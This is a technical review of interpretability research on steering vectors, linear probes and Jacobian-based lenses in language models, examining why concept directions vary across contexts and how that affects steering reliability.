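| Cosine between contexts | 2 contexts | 10 contexts | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0 |

If the cosine varies between pairs of contexts, c is the mean over all pairs, and the formula still gives the contexts' average cosine with the average direction.

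The two-context column overstates how well an average direction fits a new context, because each vector makes up half of the average it is compared with. The cosine between an average over n contexts and the direction from a context outside the average is c√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c). With c = 0.2, this is 0.20 for a single context, 0.38 for ten and 0.45 for very many. Averaging over enough contexts therefore more than doubles the cosine in a new context, but adding more contexts can't raise it above √c.

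A cosine of 0.45 is an angle of 63 degrees. Suppose the output in each context responds only to the part of a step along that context's own difference. A step of length 1 along the average direction then has 45% of the effect of an equal step along the context's own difference. A step of length 2.24 has the full effect, but it also moves the activation by 2 in directions unrelated to the concept in that context. One direction can therefore have part of the effect in many contexts without matching the difference in any of them, and a larger step also increases any side effects.

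More data can make the average very precise without making it representative of the individual differences. For example, if individual differences have a typical cosine of 0.1 with one another, the average of 100 of them is about 17 degrees from the average of an unlimited number, but about 71 degrees from a typical difference.

A low cosine between individual differences also doesn't prove that the concept's direction changes with context. Each difference could be the same concept direction plus random variation between the two texts in a pair. Averaging many pairs within each context would distinguish the two explanations. If random variation alone explained a cosine of 0.2, averages over 100 pairs in each of two contexts would have a cosine of about 0.96. If their cosine stayed near 0.2, the contexts would have different directions.

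### Inputs that move the wrong way

In some contexts, the concept's difference can have a negative cosine with the average. Suppose the difference is (1, 0) in 70% of contexts and (−0.6, 0.8) in the other 30%. The average is (0.52, 0.24), which has a cosine of 0.91 with the majority's difference and −0.21 with the minority's. Steering along the average has the opposite of the intended effect in 30% of contexts, although the effect averaged over all contexts is positive.

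In 2024, Tan and colleagues found that such reversals were common. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about an assistant's personality and opinions. For each question, they added the mean difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. A question's steerability is the slope of the line fitted to these seven values. Every dataset had some questions with negative steerability, and in several datasets almost half of the questions did.

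Datasets that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. The vectors usually worked less well, but still fairly well, after the researchers added instructions for or against the behaviour to the prompt. They transferred better when the model's unsteered behaviour was similar in the old and new settings. This is inconvenient because steering is often meant to produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show.

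Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested whether better training prompts would solve the problem. They used 36 of these datasets and the same Llama model, with 250 training questions and 500 test questions for each vector. They compared seven types of training prompt, each with at least one of three elements: an answer letter already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples.

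Vectors from all seven prompt types had a positive average effect, and none was clearly better than the others. About a third of test questions moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Vectors from different prompt types had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.86, even though the underlying questions were the same. Vectors this different can all have a positive effect on average because two perpendicular vectors can each be 45 degrees from a direction that works.

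Braun's master's thesis on the same experiments, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that datasets that were easy to steer with one prompt type were largely easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Which individual questions were easy to steer varied much more between prompt types, and some pairs had negative correlations. Whether steering shifts the answer to a question the wrong way therefore depends on the vector as well as on the question.

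### Predicting steering success from the training activations

Braun and colleagues tested two properties of the training activations as predictors. Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the mean difference. Separation is how far apart the positive and negative activations lie along the mean-difference line, relative to their spread:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²)),

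where m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two sets on the line, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. With averages at 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both sets gives d′ = 4, and the sets hardly overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives d′ = 1, and they overlap heavily. Datasets with higher agreement or higher separation had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

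Agreement was far from perfect even in the most steerable datasets. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, individual differences there were about twice as long as their mean, and in the least steerable datasets they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine with the mean is the inverse of this ratio, or about 0.5 for the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 for the least steerable. The typical angles are then about 60 degrees and over 75 degrees.

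The answer letters could explain some of this disagreement. Suppose the behaviour contributes (1, 0) in every question, while the letters contribute (0, 2) in the half where the intended answer is A and (0, −2) in the half where it is B. Each individual difference then has a cosine of only 0.45 with the mean difference, even though the behaviour's direction never changes.

Prompts with an instruction but no answer letter gave much more consistent differences than prompts with filled-in answers. For most datasets, a vector from ten pairs of these instruction-only prompts had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full data. But these vectors didn't steer better. One possible reason is that every pair contains the same contrast between an encouraging and a discouraging instruction, which makes the differences agree whether or not they represent the behaviour well. The test may also have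 favoured the vectors from filled-in answers, because its prompts had the same format. Agreement between differences therefore seems useful for comparing datasets that use the same kind of prompt, but not for choosing between kinds of prompt.

The thesis also uses a linear discriminant and logistic regression to find other directions that separate the two sets. Both separated them almost completely, even in datasets that were hard to steer. This is weaker evidence of a hidden linear representation than it looks, because the classifiers were tested on the same 1,000 activations they were trained on. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 training points, whatever their labels.

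Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested similar predictors on a wider range of models. They used six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Besides directional agreement, they measured a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the two classes. For every combination of dataset and layer, they compared these predictors with steerability on new questions:

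| Predictor | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Dimension of the set of differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 |

The ranges cover the six models. The correlations for the first two predictors remained substantial when the researchers controlled for the dataset or the layer. A correlation between 0.63 and 0.82 accounts for 40 to 67% of the variance, which is enough to identify datasets that are likely to fail but not to guarantee success on the others. Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor, but directional agreement had a slightly higher rank correlation in all six models, so the two are about equally good.

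The two measures are closely related. If the activations in a pair vary independently and the differences have similar lengths, the squared agreement is roughly S / (1 + S), where S is the signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 0.25 corresponds to an agreement of about 0.45. Pairing loosens this relation because a shift that a context causes in both texts counts as noise in S but cancels in the differences.

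To explain why these measures predict steerability, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations from one true concept direction and many overlapping noise features. Both measures had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction. They were weakly related to the number of active noise features and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. The researchers conclude that steering works to the extent that the mean difference recovers the true direction. But they built the artificial data with a single true direction, so the experiment can't show whether low agreement in a real model comes from noise around one direction or from several directions in different contexts.

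Good separation isn't enough for steering either, because later layers may not use the direction. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested 24 families of concepts and found cases where a concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the output. Steering had no effect in those cases, and worked only at late layers where the concept was aligned.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

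All these predictors apply to whole datasets. To explain differences between individual inputs, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) argue in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that two steering vectors at the same angle to the ideal direction for an input can have opposite results.

Let r be the activation for one input, and r′ an activation that leads to a fluent answer expressing the concept. The difference r′ − r is the ideal change for this input, and its direction is the axis of the cylinder. Under the hypothesis, this difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts, whose directions may overlap. The contributions add up to a vector along the axis, so their components perpendicular to the axis must cancel.

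For example, let the ideal change be (2, 0), with the target concept contributing (1, 1) and all other concepts together contributing (1, −1). The steering vectors (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) are both about 27 degrees from the ideal change. The hypothesis predicts that (1, 0.5) will make the target concept appear early, because it leans toward that concept's contribution, and that (1, −0.5) will make it appear late or not at all, because it leans toward the contribution of the other concepts.

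A real model has thousands of directions perpendicular to the axis. Gao and colleagues keep only the perpendicular part of the target concept and the main direction of variation among the other concepts. These two directions span what they call the normal plane. A steering vector's angle within this plane is its phase. Sensitive sectors are the ranges of phase in which the target concept outweighs the others.

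Another input could have the same ideal change but with the contributions reversed, so that the target concept contributes (1, −1). The vector (1, −0.5) would then be better. Gao and colleagues prove that the ideal change and the steering vector can't determine the sensitive sector, although they do determine the length of the perpendicular part. Under the hypothesis, every concept's direction stays constant, and inputs respond differently because they need different mixtures of concepts.

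The main tests used 100 AxBench concepts on Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with a later check on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The ideal change came from comparing an ordinary prompt with the same prompt plus an instruction to express the concept. A language model classified each answer as normal, expressing the concept, or corrupted, and a human annotator agreed with 94% of 102 sampled judgements.

In one test, the researchers gradually removed the part of the mean difference perpendicular to the ideal change. As they had predicted, both the concept and corrupted text then appeared only at higher steering strengths. Output was most stable when they removed the perpendicular part completely. Some of this is unsurprising, because removing part of a vector makes the whole change smaller. But the part along the ideal change stayed the same, so the result suggests that the perpendicular part helps to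 express the concept.

Another test fitted a formula in which steerability is proportional to sinᵐθ·cosⁿθ, where θ is the angle between the steering vector and the ideal change. The correlation had a single peak as m + n increased, which the researchers take as support. But the formula is hard to accept because, for any positive m, it gives zero steerability at θ = 0, the direction the hypothesis describes as ideal.

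The remaining prediction was that inputs with similar ideal changes need not respond alike. For pairs of inputs with the same concept, the researchers correlated the cosine between the ideal changes with the difference in the steering strength at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.03 in Gemma and 0.02 in Qwen, neither significant. This fits the hypothesis, but it also fits any other explanation in which the strength an input needs is hard to predict or measure.

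Gao and colleagues also looked for the cylinder directly. For a single input, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target answer. They used the first principal component of these vectors as the axis and the next two as the normal plane. In Gemma, the three components explained 95% of the variance among the vectors. However, each optimisation started from a rescaled copy of the same ideal change, which makes a dominant axis more likely.

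The loss, which is low when the target answer is likely, varied by 6.05 along the axis and by 0.51 between phases. With random directions instead of the cylinder's, it varied by 1.59 and 0.07. So the phase mattered more in the cylinder's plane than in a random one, but much less than the position along the axis. A simpler possible explanation is that the loss falls steadily in one direction of the plane, which would make half of the phases look sensitive and the opposite half insensitive, whatever the mixture of concepts.

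In a talk on *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, Gao (2026) concludes that trends over many inputs are reliable but outcomes for single inputs are not. The proof supports a narrower claim, that the ideal change and the steering vector alone are not enough to predict the outcome. The model's activations contain more information, and *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) tries to use them to predict, before the model finishes its answer, whether a steering attempt will succeed.

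### Shifted scores and rotated directions in probes

Differences between contexts also affect probes, whether by shifting the scores or by rotating the concept's direction. For a probe with vector w, the average score of positive examples in context k exceeds that of negative examples by w · δₖ. If the two classes are equally common and their scores have the same spread, the best threshold is midway between the two averages.

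If the context moves both classes by the same vector, the midpoint may change but w · δₖ does not. A shift along w puts the old threshold in the wrong place, and a new threshold restores the original accuracy. If δₖ rotates away from w, the gap between the classes along w shrinks, and changing the threshold cannot restore the original accuracy.

The table's example assumes normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, averages that were originally 4 apart, and equally common classes. For the rotations, it also assumes that the midpoint doesn't change. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold.

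| Change in the new context | Accuracy, old threshold | Accuracy, best threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 98% | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 2 | 75% | 98% | 0.998 |
| Difference rotates by 63 degrees | 81% | 81% | 0.90 |
| Difference rotates by 90 degrees | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Difference rotates by 117 degrees | 19% | 50% | 0.10 |

The 63-degree row has the same cosine as before, 0.45, so a direction that matches no context can still detect the concept fairly well in many of them. At 117 degrees the gap is negative, and only reversing the probe would restore the accuracy to 81%. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, the margin became negative for questions on the topic, so changing the threshold could not have repaired the probe for those questions.

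Researchers can use AUROC to tell the two problems apart, but only if they compute it separately in each context. Suppose AUROC is 0.998 within each of two contexts, but all scores are 4 higher in the second. Pooling the contexts lowers AUROC to about 0.87, because negative examples from the second context score as high as positive examples from the first. Someone who saw only the pooled figure could wrongly conclude that the direction is poor.

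Finding the new threshold usually takes some labelled examples from the new context. Without labels, a rise in the average score is ambiguous, because the concept could be more common there.

A shared shift is less of a problem for steering than for scoring, because the same vector still leads from the negative centroid to the positive one, although later layers may respond to it differently in the new context. A rotation both makes the scores less informative and leaves the steering vector pointing in the wrong direction.

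## The direction that raises a concept at a single activation

A per-context difference is an average over many texts. For a single activation, researchers can use the Jacobian to calculate which small change would most increase the probability of words for a concept. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did this at many activations and found that the best directions for the same concept mostly point different ways.

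### From a change in the activation to a change in probability

Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the total probability of a list of words. For refusal, the list would include "cannot" and "won't". Let r be a vector with one entry per token, where each entry is 1 if its token is on the list and 0 otherwise.

Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the logits by about Jv. Each entry of the Jacobian J gives the change in one logit per unit change in one number of the activation. If Δz(y) is the change in the logit of token y, the softmax changes the token's probability by about

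Δp(y) = p(y)·(Δz(y) − m), where m = Σ p(y)Δz(y).

Here m is the average change in the logits, weighted by probability. A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than this average. Adding up the changes for the tokens on the list gives

Σ r(y)p(y)(Δz(y) − m) = Cov(r, Jv),

the covariance between being on the list and the change in the logit, with every token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so the change in the concept's probability is about

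σ(Jv) · σ(r) · Corr(r, Jv).

Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment:

- Capacity, σ(Jv), measures how unevenly v changes the logits of the likely tokens. If every logit rises by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the capacity is zero.
- Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)), where P is the concept's current probability. It is 0.5 when P is 50%, 0.1 when P is 1% and 0.01 when P is 0.01%. It doesn't depend on v.
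- Alignment, Corr(r, Jv), is 1 if v raises the logits of all the listed tokens equally and leaves the others unchanged. If it is negative, v makes the concept less likely.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the only tokens are "green", "blue" and "red", and the list for the concept contains only "green". The activation has two numbers. Raising the first by 1 raises the logit of "green" by 2 and that of "blue" by 1. Raising the second by 1 raises only the logit of "blue", by 1. For v = (1, 0), this gives:

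| Token | Probability | On the list | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 |
| blue | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| red | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.27 |

The average change in the logits is 0.2·2 + 0.5·1 = 0.9, so "green" gains 0.2·(2 − 0.9) = 0.22. The capacity is

√(0.2·1.1² + 0.5·0.1² + 0.3·0.9²) = 0.7,

the responsiveness is √(0.2·0.8) = 0.4, and the alignment is 0.22/(0.7·0.4) = 0.79.

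These figures are per unit of v and hold exactly only for tiny steps. For a step of (0.1, 0), the formula predicts that "green" gains 0.022, and the true gain is 0.023. For a step of (1, 0), it predicts 0.22, and the true gain is 0.27.

The alignment is below 1 because v also raises the logit of "blue". Lowering the second number cancels this effect, so the vector (1, −1) raises only the logit of "green" and has an alignment of 1.

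### The locally effective direction

The general formula for this direction is

v* ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹JᵀFr, with G = JᵀFJ.

The matrix F converts small changes in the logits into changes in the probabilities. Its diagonal entries are p(y)(1 − p(y)) and its other entries are −p(y)p(y′). The vector JᵀFr is the gradient, the direction in which the concept's probability rises fastest per unit of distance. The matrix G describes how sensitive the output is to each direction, and vᵀGv is the square of the capacity. The small number λ, which was 0.0001 in the experiments, keeps the inverse stable.

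In the example, the gradient is (0.22, −0.1), and multiplying it by the inverse of G gives (0.5, −0.5), which is parallel to (1, −1). For a step of a given length, the gradient gives the largest gain for "green". The direction v* instead gives the largest gain for a given amount of change in the whole output, so it disturbs the other tokens as little as possible.

### Capacity and responsiveness in four models

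Shafran and Geva tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B at five depths, with 50 concepts from AxBench. GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 openings such as "The main takeaway is", once for each concept and once neutrally. Shafran and Geva used these sentences to compute a mean difference and train a linear probe for each concept.

To test whether capacity predicts real changes, they moved activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths. The predicted change in the output distribution closely matched the observed one. The output was also sensitive to very few directions. Their effective number is (Σsᵢ)²/Σsᵢ², where the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of G. It equals 10 if ten directions matter equally and the rest don't matter. The median effective number was between 23 and 47 in the four models, or about 1% of the dimensions, and it was lowest in early layers. This is partly due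 to the softmax, because if only 20 tokens have any real chance of coming next, at most 19 directions can change their relative probabilities.

Mean-difference directions had 90% more capacity than random directions and 26% more than probes, while probes had 38% more than random directions. This helps explain why the mean difference steered better than the probe in AxBench. But capacity measures every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the concept.

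For responsiveness, the researchers measured which tokens gained probability when they steered the model. As long as the text remained fluent, about 94.5% of the gain went to the 2.5% of tokens that had been most likely before steering. Random directions gave the same pattern, which suggests that the context limits which tokens steering can make more likely. This limit is loose, though, since 2.5% of a 128,000-token vocabulary is 3,200 tokens.

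### Do the directions transfer between contexts?

The researchers computed locally effective directions at up to 16 positions in each of eight neutral texts. In early layers, the directions for the same concept at different activations were nearly perpendicular. In later layers, they were more similar to one another than to the directions for other concepts, but their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 in most of the models.

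Two directions can have similar effects even if they are perpendicular, so the researchers also tested whether a direction from one context worked in another. They divided the direction's alignment in the new context by the alignment of that context's own best direction. This ratio was below 0.1 in early layers and at most 0.4 in later ones.

The three-token example shows how these measures can differ. Suppose a second context is identical except that raising the second number lowers the logit of "blue" by 1. The locally effective direction is then (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the first context's (1, −1). Using (1, −1) in the second context raises the logits of "green" and "blue" by 2 each, and its alignment is still 0.33, a third of the best possible. The average of the two directions, (1, 0), has an alignment of 0.79 in both contexts, for the same reason that an average of conflicting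 differences can still steer.

### How the position changes the effect

The effect of a fixed direction also varies within one prompt. Shafran and Geva considered adding the mean difference for "green" at each position in the text "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is". They measured the effect on the probability of "green" as the next word, so responsiveness was the same in every case.

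The final position had the highest capacity, more than three times that of earlier positions. But the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green" seven positions earlier, and adding the direction at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of adding it at the final position.

In a larger test on 16,000 excerpts of web text, the researchers added mean differences at each of the last eight positions and compared cases where capacity, responsiveness and alignment were each high (top quarter) or low (bottom quarter). Compared with cases where all three were high, the gain in the concept's probability was 84% smaller when only capacity was low and 95% smaller when only responsiveness was low. Low alignment could make the concept less likely, and when all three were low the effect was practically zero.

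Some of this is true by definition, because the predicted effect is the product of the factors, so a low factor makes it small. The test mainly shows that the prediction remains useful for steps of realistic size. A steering experiment provides more independent evidence, because a language model judged whole continuations for the concept and fluency. The researchers added the mean difference at only a quarter of the positions, which they chose again before each new token. Choosing the positions with the highest predicted effect gave better scores than choosing at random in 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, by 44% on average. Choosing those with the lowest predicted effect reduced the scores by 15.5%.

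### Causal probes

If a probe steers badly because part of its direction has little effect on the output, removing that part should help. For each concept and layer, Shafran and Geva averaged G over the positive and neutral training texts, including effects on up to seven later tokens. They kept up to 128 directions with the largest average capacity, then trained a linear probe, which they call a causal probe, that could use only these directions.

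In the main steering test, the models continued 16 neutral openings while the researchers added the probe's direction at every step. The scoring followed AxBench but left out the relevance rating. The median improvement over an ordinary probe was 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Most of the improvement came from the models expressing the concept more clearly, and fluency changed little. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%.

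Causal probes often did no better than the mean difference, which takes far less computation, so they are more useful as evidence about why probes steer badly than as a new steering method. They also show that the directions used in different contexts have something in common. The researchers chose the 128 directions by averaging over many texts, yet the small fixed subspace they span contained a direction that, in new texts, still detected the concept well and steered much better than the ordinary probe.

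### Is the concept stored differently in each context?

A locally effective direction depends on how later layers and the softmax use the activation, as well as on what the activation represents. The low cosines in these experiments therefore don't show that a model stores each concept in a different direction in every context.

In the three-token example, the logit of "green" depends only on the first number, in the same way in both contexts. The model could therefore store "green" along (1, 0) in both. The second number affects only the logit of "blue", but it does so differently in each context, and the locally effective directions for "green" are perpendicular only because of this difference. The locally effective direction for a concept can thus change because of an unrelated word.

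The inverse of G can also exaggerate differences. Suppose the output is a thousand times less sensitive to an activation's second number than to its first, so G is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.001. Let the gradients in two contexts be (0.1, 0.001) and (0.1, −0.001), which are almost identical. With λ = 0.0001, the formula turns them into about (0.10, 0.91) and (0.10, −0.91), which have a cosine of −0.98. Yet each direction keeps 83% of the best possible alignment in the other context. Low cosines between locally effective directions are therefore weak evidence by themselves, and the poor transfer between contexts is more informative.

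Poor transfer could still come from the word lists. Shafran and Geva put a token on a concept's list if it occurred at least once in the positive training sentences and never in the neutral ones. If one sentence about trust mentioned a bridge and no neutral sentence did, "bridge" would count as a trust word. The best way to raise the probability of the list might then be to raise "bridge" in a text about rivers, where it is already fairly likely, and "faithful" in a text about marriage. Even with a perfect list, grammar would matter, because a noun can follow "the" but a verb usually can't. The best direction could vary with the words that fit each position, even if the model represents trust the same way throughout.

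The researchers also used the same eight texts for all 50 concepts, so the range of contexts is small. A more direct test would use short lists of unmistakable concept words and compare positions where the same words fit. It could also check whether the mean differences computed within each context disagree as much as the locally effective directions do. If the mean differences agreed, the disagreement among the locally effective directions would come from how later layers use the concept.

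### Averaging the Jacobian over contexts

Another way to look for a shared direction is to average the Jacobians themselves. Huang and Wang (2026) explain in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* that a single Jacobian mixes how the model uses an activation in the current context with the activation's general effect on later outputs. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It averages Jacobians over contexts to isolate the general effect.

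For each layer, the J-lens takes the Jacobians from an activation to the final activations at the same and later positions, and averages them over many positions and prompts into one fixed matrix K. Multiplying a middle-layer activation by K and then applying the final normalisation and the unembedding gives a ranking of words, which researchers read as the contents of the activation. K also gives every token y a fixed direction, Kᵀu(y).

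Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, explain what survives the averaging. They define the context coherence of a direction v as the length of its average effect divided by the average length of its effects:

‖average of G_c v‖ / average of ‖G_c v‖,

where G_c is the Jacobian in context c, averaged over later positions (it isn't the sensitivity matrix G above). If v has the effect (1, 0) in one context and (0, 1) in another, the average effect is (0.5, 0.5) and the coherence is 0.71. If the effects are opposite, the coherence is 0. The average matrix favours directions that have large effects which agree across contexts and across later positions. In the three-token example, the effect of the second number cancels completely, and only the first number remains.

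The J-lens is designed to find what contexts share, so its success doesn't show that the individual Jacobians are alike. Ostrow and colleagues found that in four open language models, the singular values of the average Jacobian, which describe how strongly it amplifies different directions, looked quite different from those of individual Jacobians.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory only on artificial data. In one test, small transformers tracked three hidden states, and a separate signal sometimes reversed the meaning of the observed token. The lens ranked the states by how consistently the model had to use them, as the theory predicts. Even for a state whose observations were reversed half the time, coherence was much higher in the transformers than in the ideal solution. They suggest that transformers may be biased towards processing information the same way in every context.

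### What an average slope can miss

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations are normally distributed, the average Jacobian equals the slope of the linear regression that best predicts the final activations.

For example, let the output be h³, where h is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The slope at h is 3h², which is 0 at h = 0, the most common value, and 12 at h = 2. The average slope and the slope of the best-fitting line are both 3. If h is instead 1 or −1 with equal probability, the average slope is still 3, but the best-fitting line has a slope of 1.

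Ostrow and colleagues object that the activations of real transformers are far from normally distributed, with a few extremely large values. Yan and colleagues also analyse the error this causes. In Qwen3-8B, this error and the error from curvature were both largest in early layers, which could explain why the J-lens often gives meaningless words there. Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs dominates the average. The lens improved when it used only the 10 to 20% of positions with the strongest effects. Much of the remaining variation between Jacobians may therefore be noise for this purpose.

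### Evidence for shared directions

Nanda (2026), in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, gives a reason to expect shared directions. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" even though the later text may not involve his sport. Many later computations might use this fact, and many other names also lead to basketball. A consistent direction for "basketball" would let every computation that produces the concept pass it to every computation that uses it. A concept that only one part of the model produces and only one other part uses wouldn't need such a direction.

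The strongest evidence comes from interventions. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model has to identify France, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the J-lens direction of such an intermediate concept with that of another can change the answer to match. In the layers where the model should be representing the intermediate concept, this worked better than swapping the directions of the answers. In an arithmetic task, ordinary mean differences worked in the same layers as the J-lens directions, so the result doesn't depend on using Jacobians.

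Nanda also reports that a J-lens from 10 prompts worked almost as well as one from 1,000, and that even one prompt gave respectable results. This suggests that the Jacobians share a sizeable component. But even one prompt averages over many positions, so the Jacobians at two single activations could still be dissimilar. Nanda expects the average directions to be noisy and thinks the noise matters more for interventions than for reading activations.

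*J-Lens*, an attempted replication on GPT-2, found that the J-lens did worse than the simpler logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to a middle activation. On one measure, the J-lens did worse at all 11 layers, and increasing the number of text sequences from 30 to 150 hardly changed the result. Too little data is unlikely to be the explanation, since the original needed few prompts. GPT-2's age and small size may matter more.

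### Clearer directions in early layers

Shafran and Geva found almost no agreement between locally effective directions in the early layers, where the J-lens is also least readable. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors accumulate when researchers compute derivatives through many layers. Their R-lens leaves the model's output unchanged but alters the derivative calculation. For example, it treats the divisor used to normalise the residual stream as a constant, and it replaces the slope of a curved activation function with a simpler multiplier. It then averages over contexts as the J-lens does.

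One question asked for the capital of the country where sushi originated. The R-lens ranked "Japan" highly at the word "sushi" in layer 2, while the J-lens did so only in layer 14. To test whether these directions affect the output, the researchers took 30 such questions and removed the direction for the intermediate concept, such as "Japan", from the activations. In nearly all the models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy much more than removing the J-lens direction.

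Early layers can therefore have fixed directions that matter for the answer even where ordinary derivatives don't show them clearly. This makes the nearly perpendicular directions in early layers weaker evidence of separate representations. The question remains open because the R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models, and nobody has repeated the transfer experiment with its modified derivatives.

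### Perturbing activations by a finite amount

A derivative describes only very small steps. To study larger ones, researchers can move an activation by increasing amounts and measure how much later layers or the output change. Apollo Research's *Interim research report* found a plateau around real activations, where small perturbations hardly change the output. Moving along the difference between two real activations changed the output within a shorter distance than moving in a random direction.

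*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* later tested concept directions in six models, using mean differences for languages, programming languages, gender, sentiment, register and verb tense. Perturbing early activations along one of these directions affected later layers more than perturbing them along a mixture of several. The paper proposes that models suppress small, scattered disturbances but let through a change concentrated on one feature.

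These results suggest that average concept directions have a special status in the model's computation, even though the average may not match the direction in any single context. But as with capacity, a strong response doesn't show that the right words became more likely. One direction could have a strong effect in two contexts but promote different words in each.

Because of plateaus, a derivative can also fail to predict the effect of a large step. Suppose the output stays constant until a step reaches length 1, then changes by 1 for each further unit of length. The derivative at the starting point is zero, but a step of length 3 changes the output by 2. Shafran and Geva's predictions from derivatives matched the observed changes well at the layers they tested, but they used random directions for that check, which are the least likely to leave a plateau early.

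## Steering and probing with directions that depend on the activation

If the direction that raises a concept differs between contexts, a steering method can compute a new direction for each activation instead of adding the same vector to all of them. Usually the activation is the method's only input, so it must contain enough information about the context to determine the right direction.

In the two-dimensional example of news reports and poems, activations without the concept are at (0, 0) in both genres, so any rule that uses only the activation must give both genres the same direction. With the third coordinate for genre, these activations are at (0, 0, 0) for news reports and (0, 0, 4) for poems, so a rule can give the direction (1, 1, 0) to news reports and (1, −1, 0) to poems.

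### Moving toward the nearest positive examples

One such rule needs no training. Li, Li and Huang (2026), in *Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time Control in Large Language Models*, store the activations of many texts with the concept. For a new activation x, they find the 64 closest stored activations, compute their centroid c(x), and take a step of length α toward it:

x′ = x + α·(c(x) − x) / ‖c(x) − x‖.

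In the example, a news report at (0, 0, 0) is 1.4 from the positive news reports at (1, 1, 0) and 4.2 from the positive poems at (1, −1, 4). With enough examples of each genre, the news report's direction is therefore (1, 1, 0), and a poem's is (1, −1, 0). The mean difference, (1, 0, 0), is 45 degrees from both.

Li and colleagues compared this rule with the mean difference at layer 15 of Llama-2-7b-chat, using multiple-choice questions from the collection in which Tan and colleagues had found wrong-way steering. For corrigibility and coordination, which the mean difference already steers well, nearest-neighbour steering raised accuracy more for the same displacement. The paper plots these gains but doesn't give numbers for them. Neither method worked for narcissism.

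The gains may come from stepping toward a centroid rather than from using neighbours. Such a step depends on the activation, as in centroid steering with factor analyzers, even if the centroid is the same for every input. Steering toward the centroid of all positive examples would be a useful control. The neighbourhoods may also be broad. The paper's main experiments train on 400 questions per concept, and 64 neighbours would be 16% of a collection of that size.

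Storing 400 activations means storing about 1.6 million numbers, and searching them takes about as many multiplications, far fewer than the billions the model needs for each token. The bigger difficulty is collecting enough data. A few dozen examples are enough to compute a mean difference, but too few to include 64 nearby ones in every context.

### Following the gradient of a concept score

Steering Vector Fields (SVF), the main method in the same paper, replaces the stored examples with a small neural network. The network computes a score f(h) for an activation h, and training makes the score positive for texts with the concept and negative for texts without it. The steering direction is the gradient of f at h.

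A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, which would give a single direction again. In the example, the nonlinear score

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁ + x₂(1 − x₃/2) − 1

is −1 for both genres without the concept and 1 for both with it. Its gradient is (1, 1 − x₃/2, −x₂/2), which gives (1, 1, 0) for a news report without the concept and (1, −1, 0) for a poem without it. At (1, 1, 0), where the news report already has the concept, the gradient is (1, 1, −0.5), so further steering would also change the genre coordinate.

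Li and colleagues' gradient is only the direction that raises their classifier's score, although they call it a locally effective direction. Unlike Shafran and Geva's locally effective directions and causal probes, it doesn't account for how the language model responds, so it could steer as badly as an ordinary linear probe.

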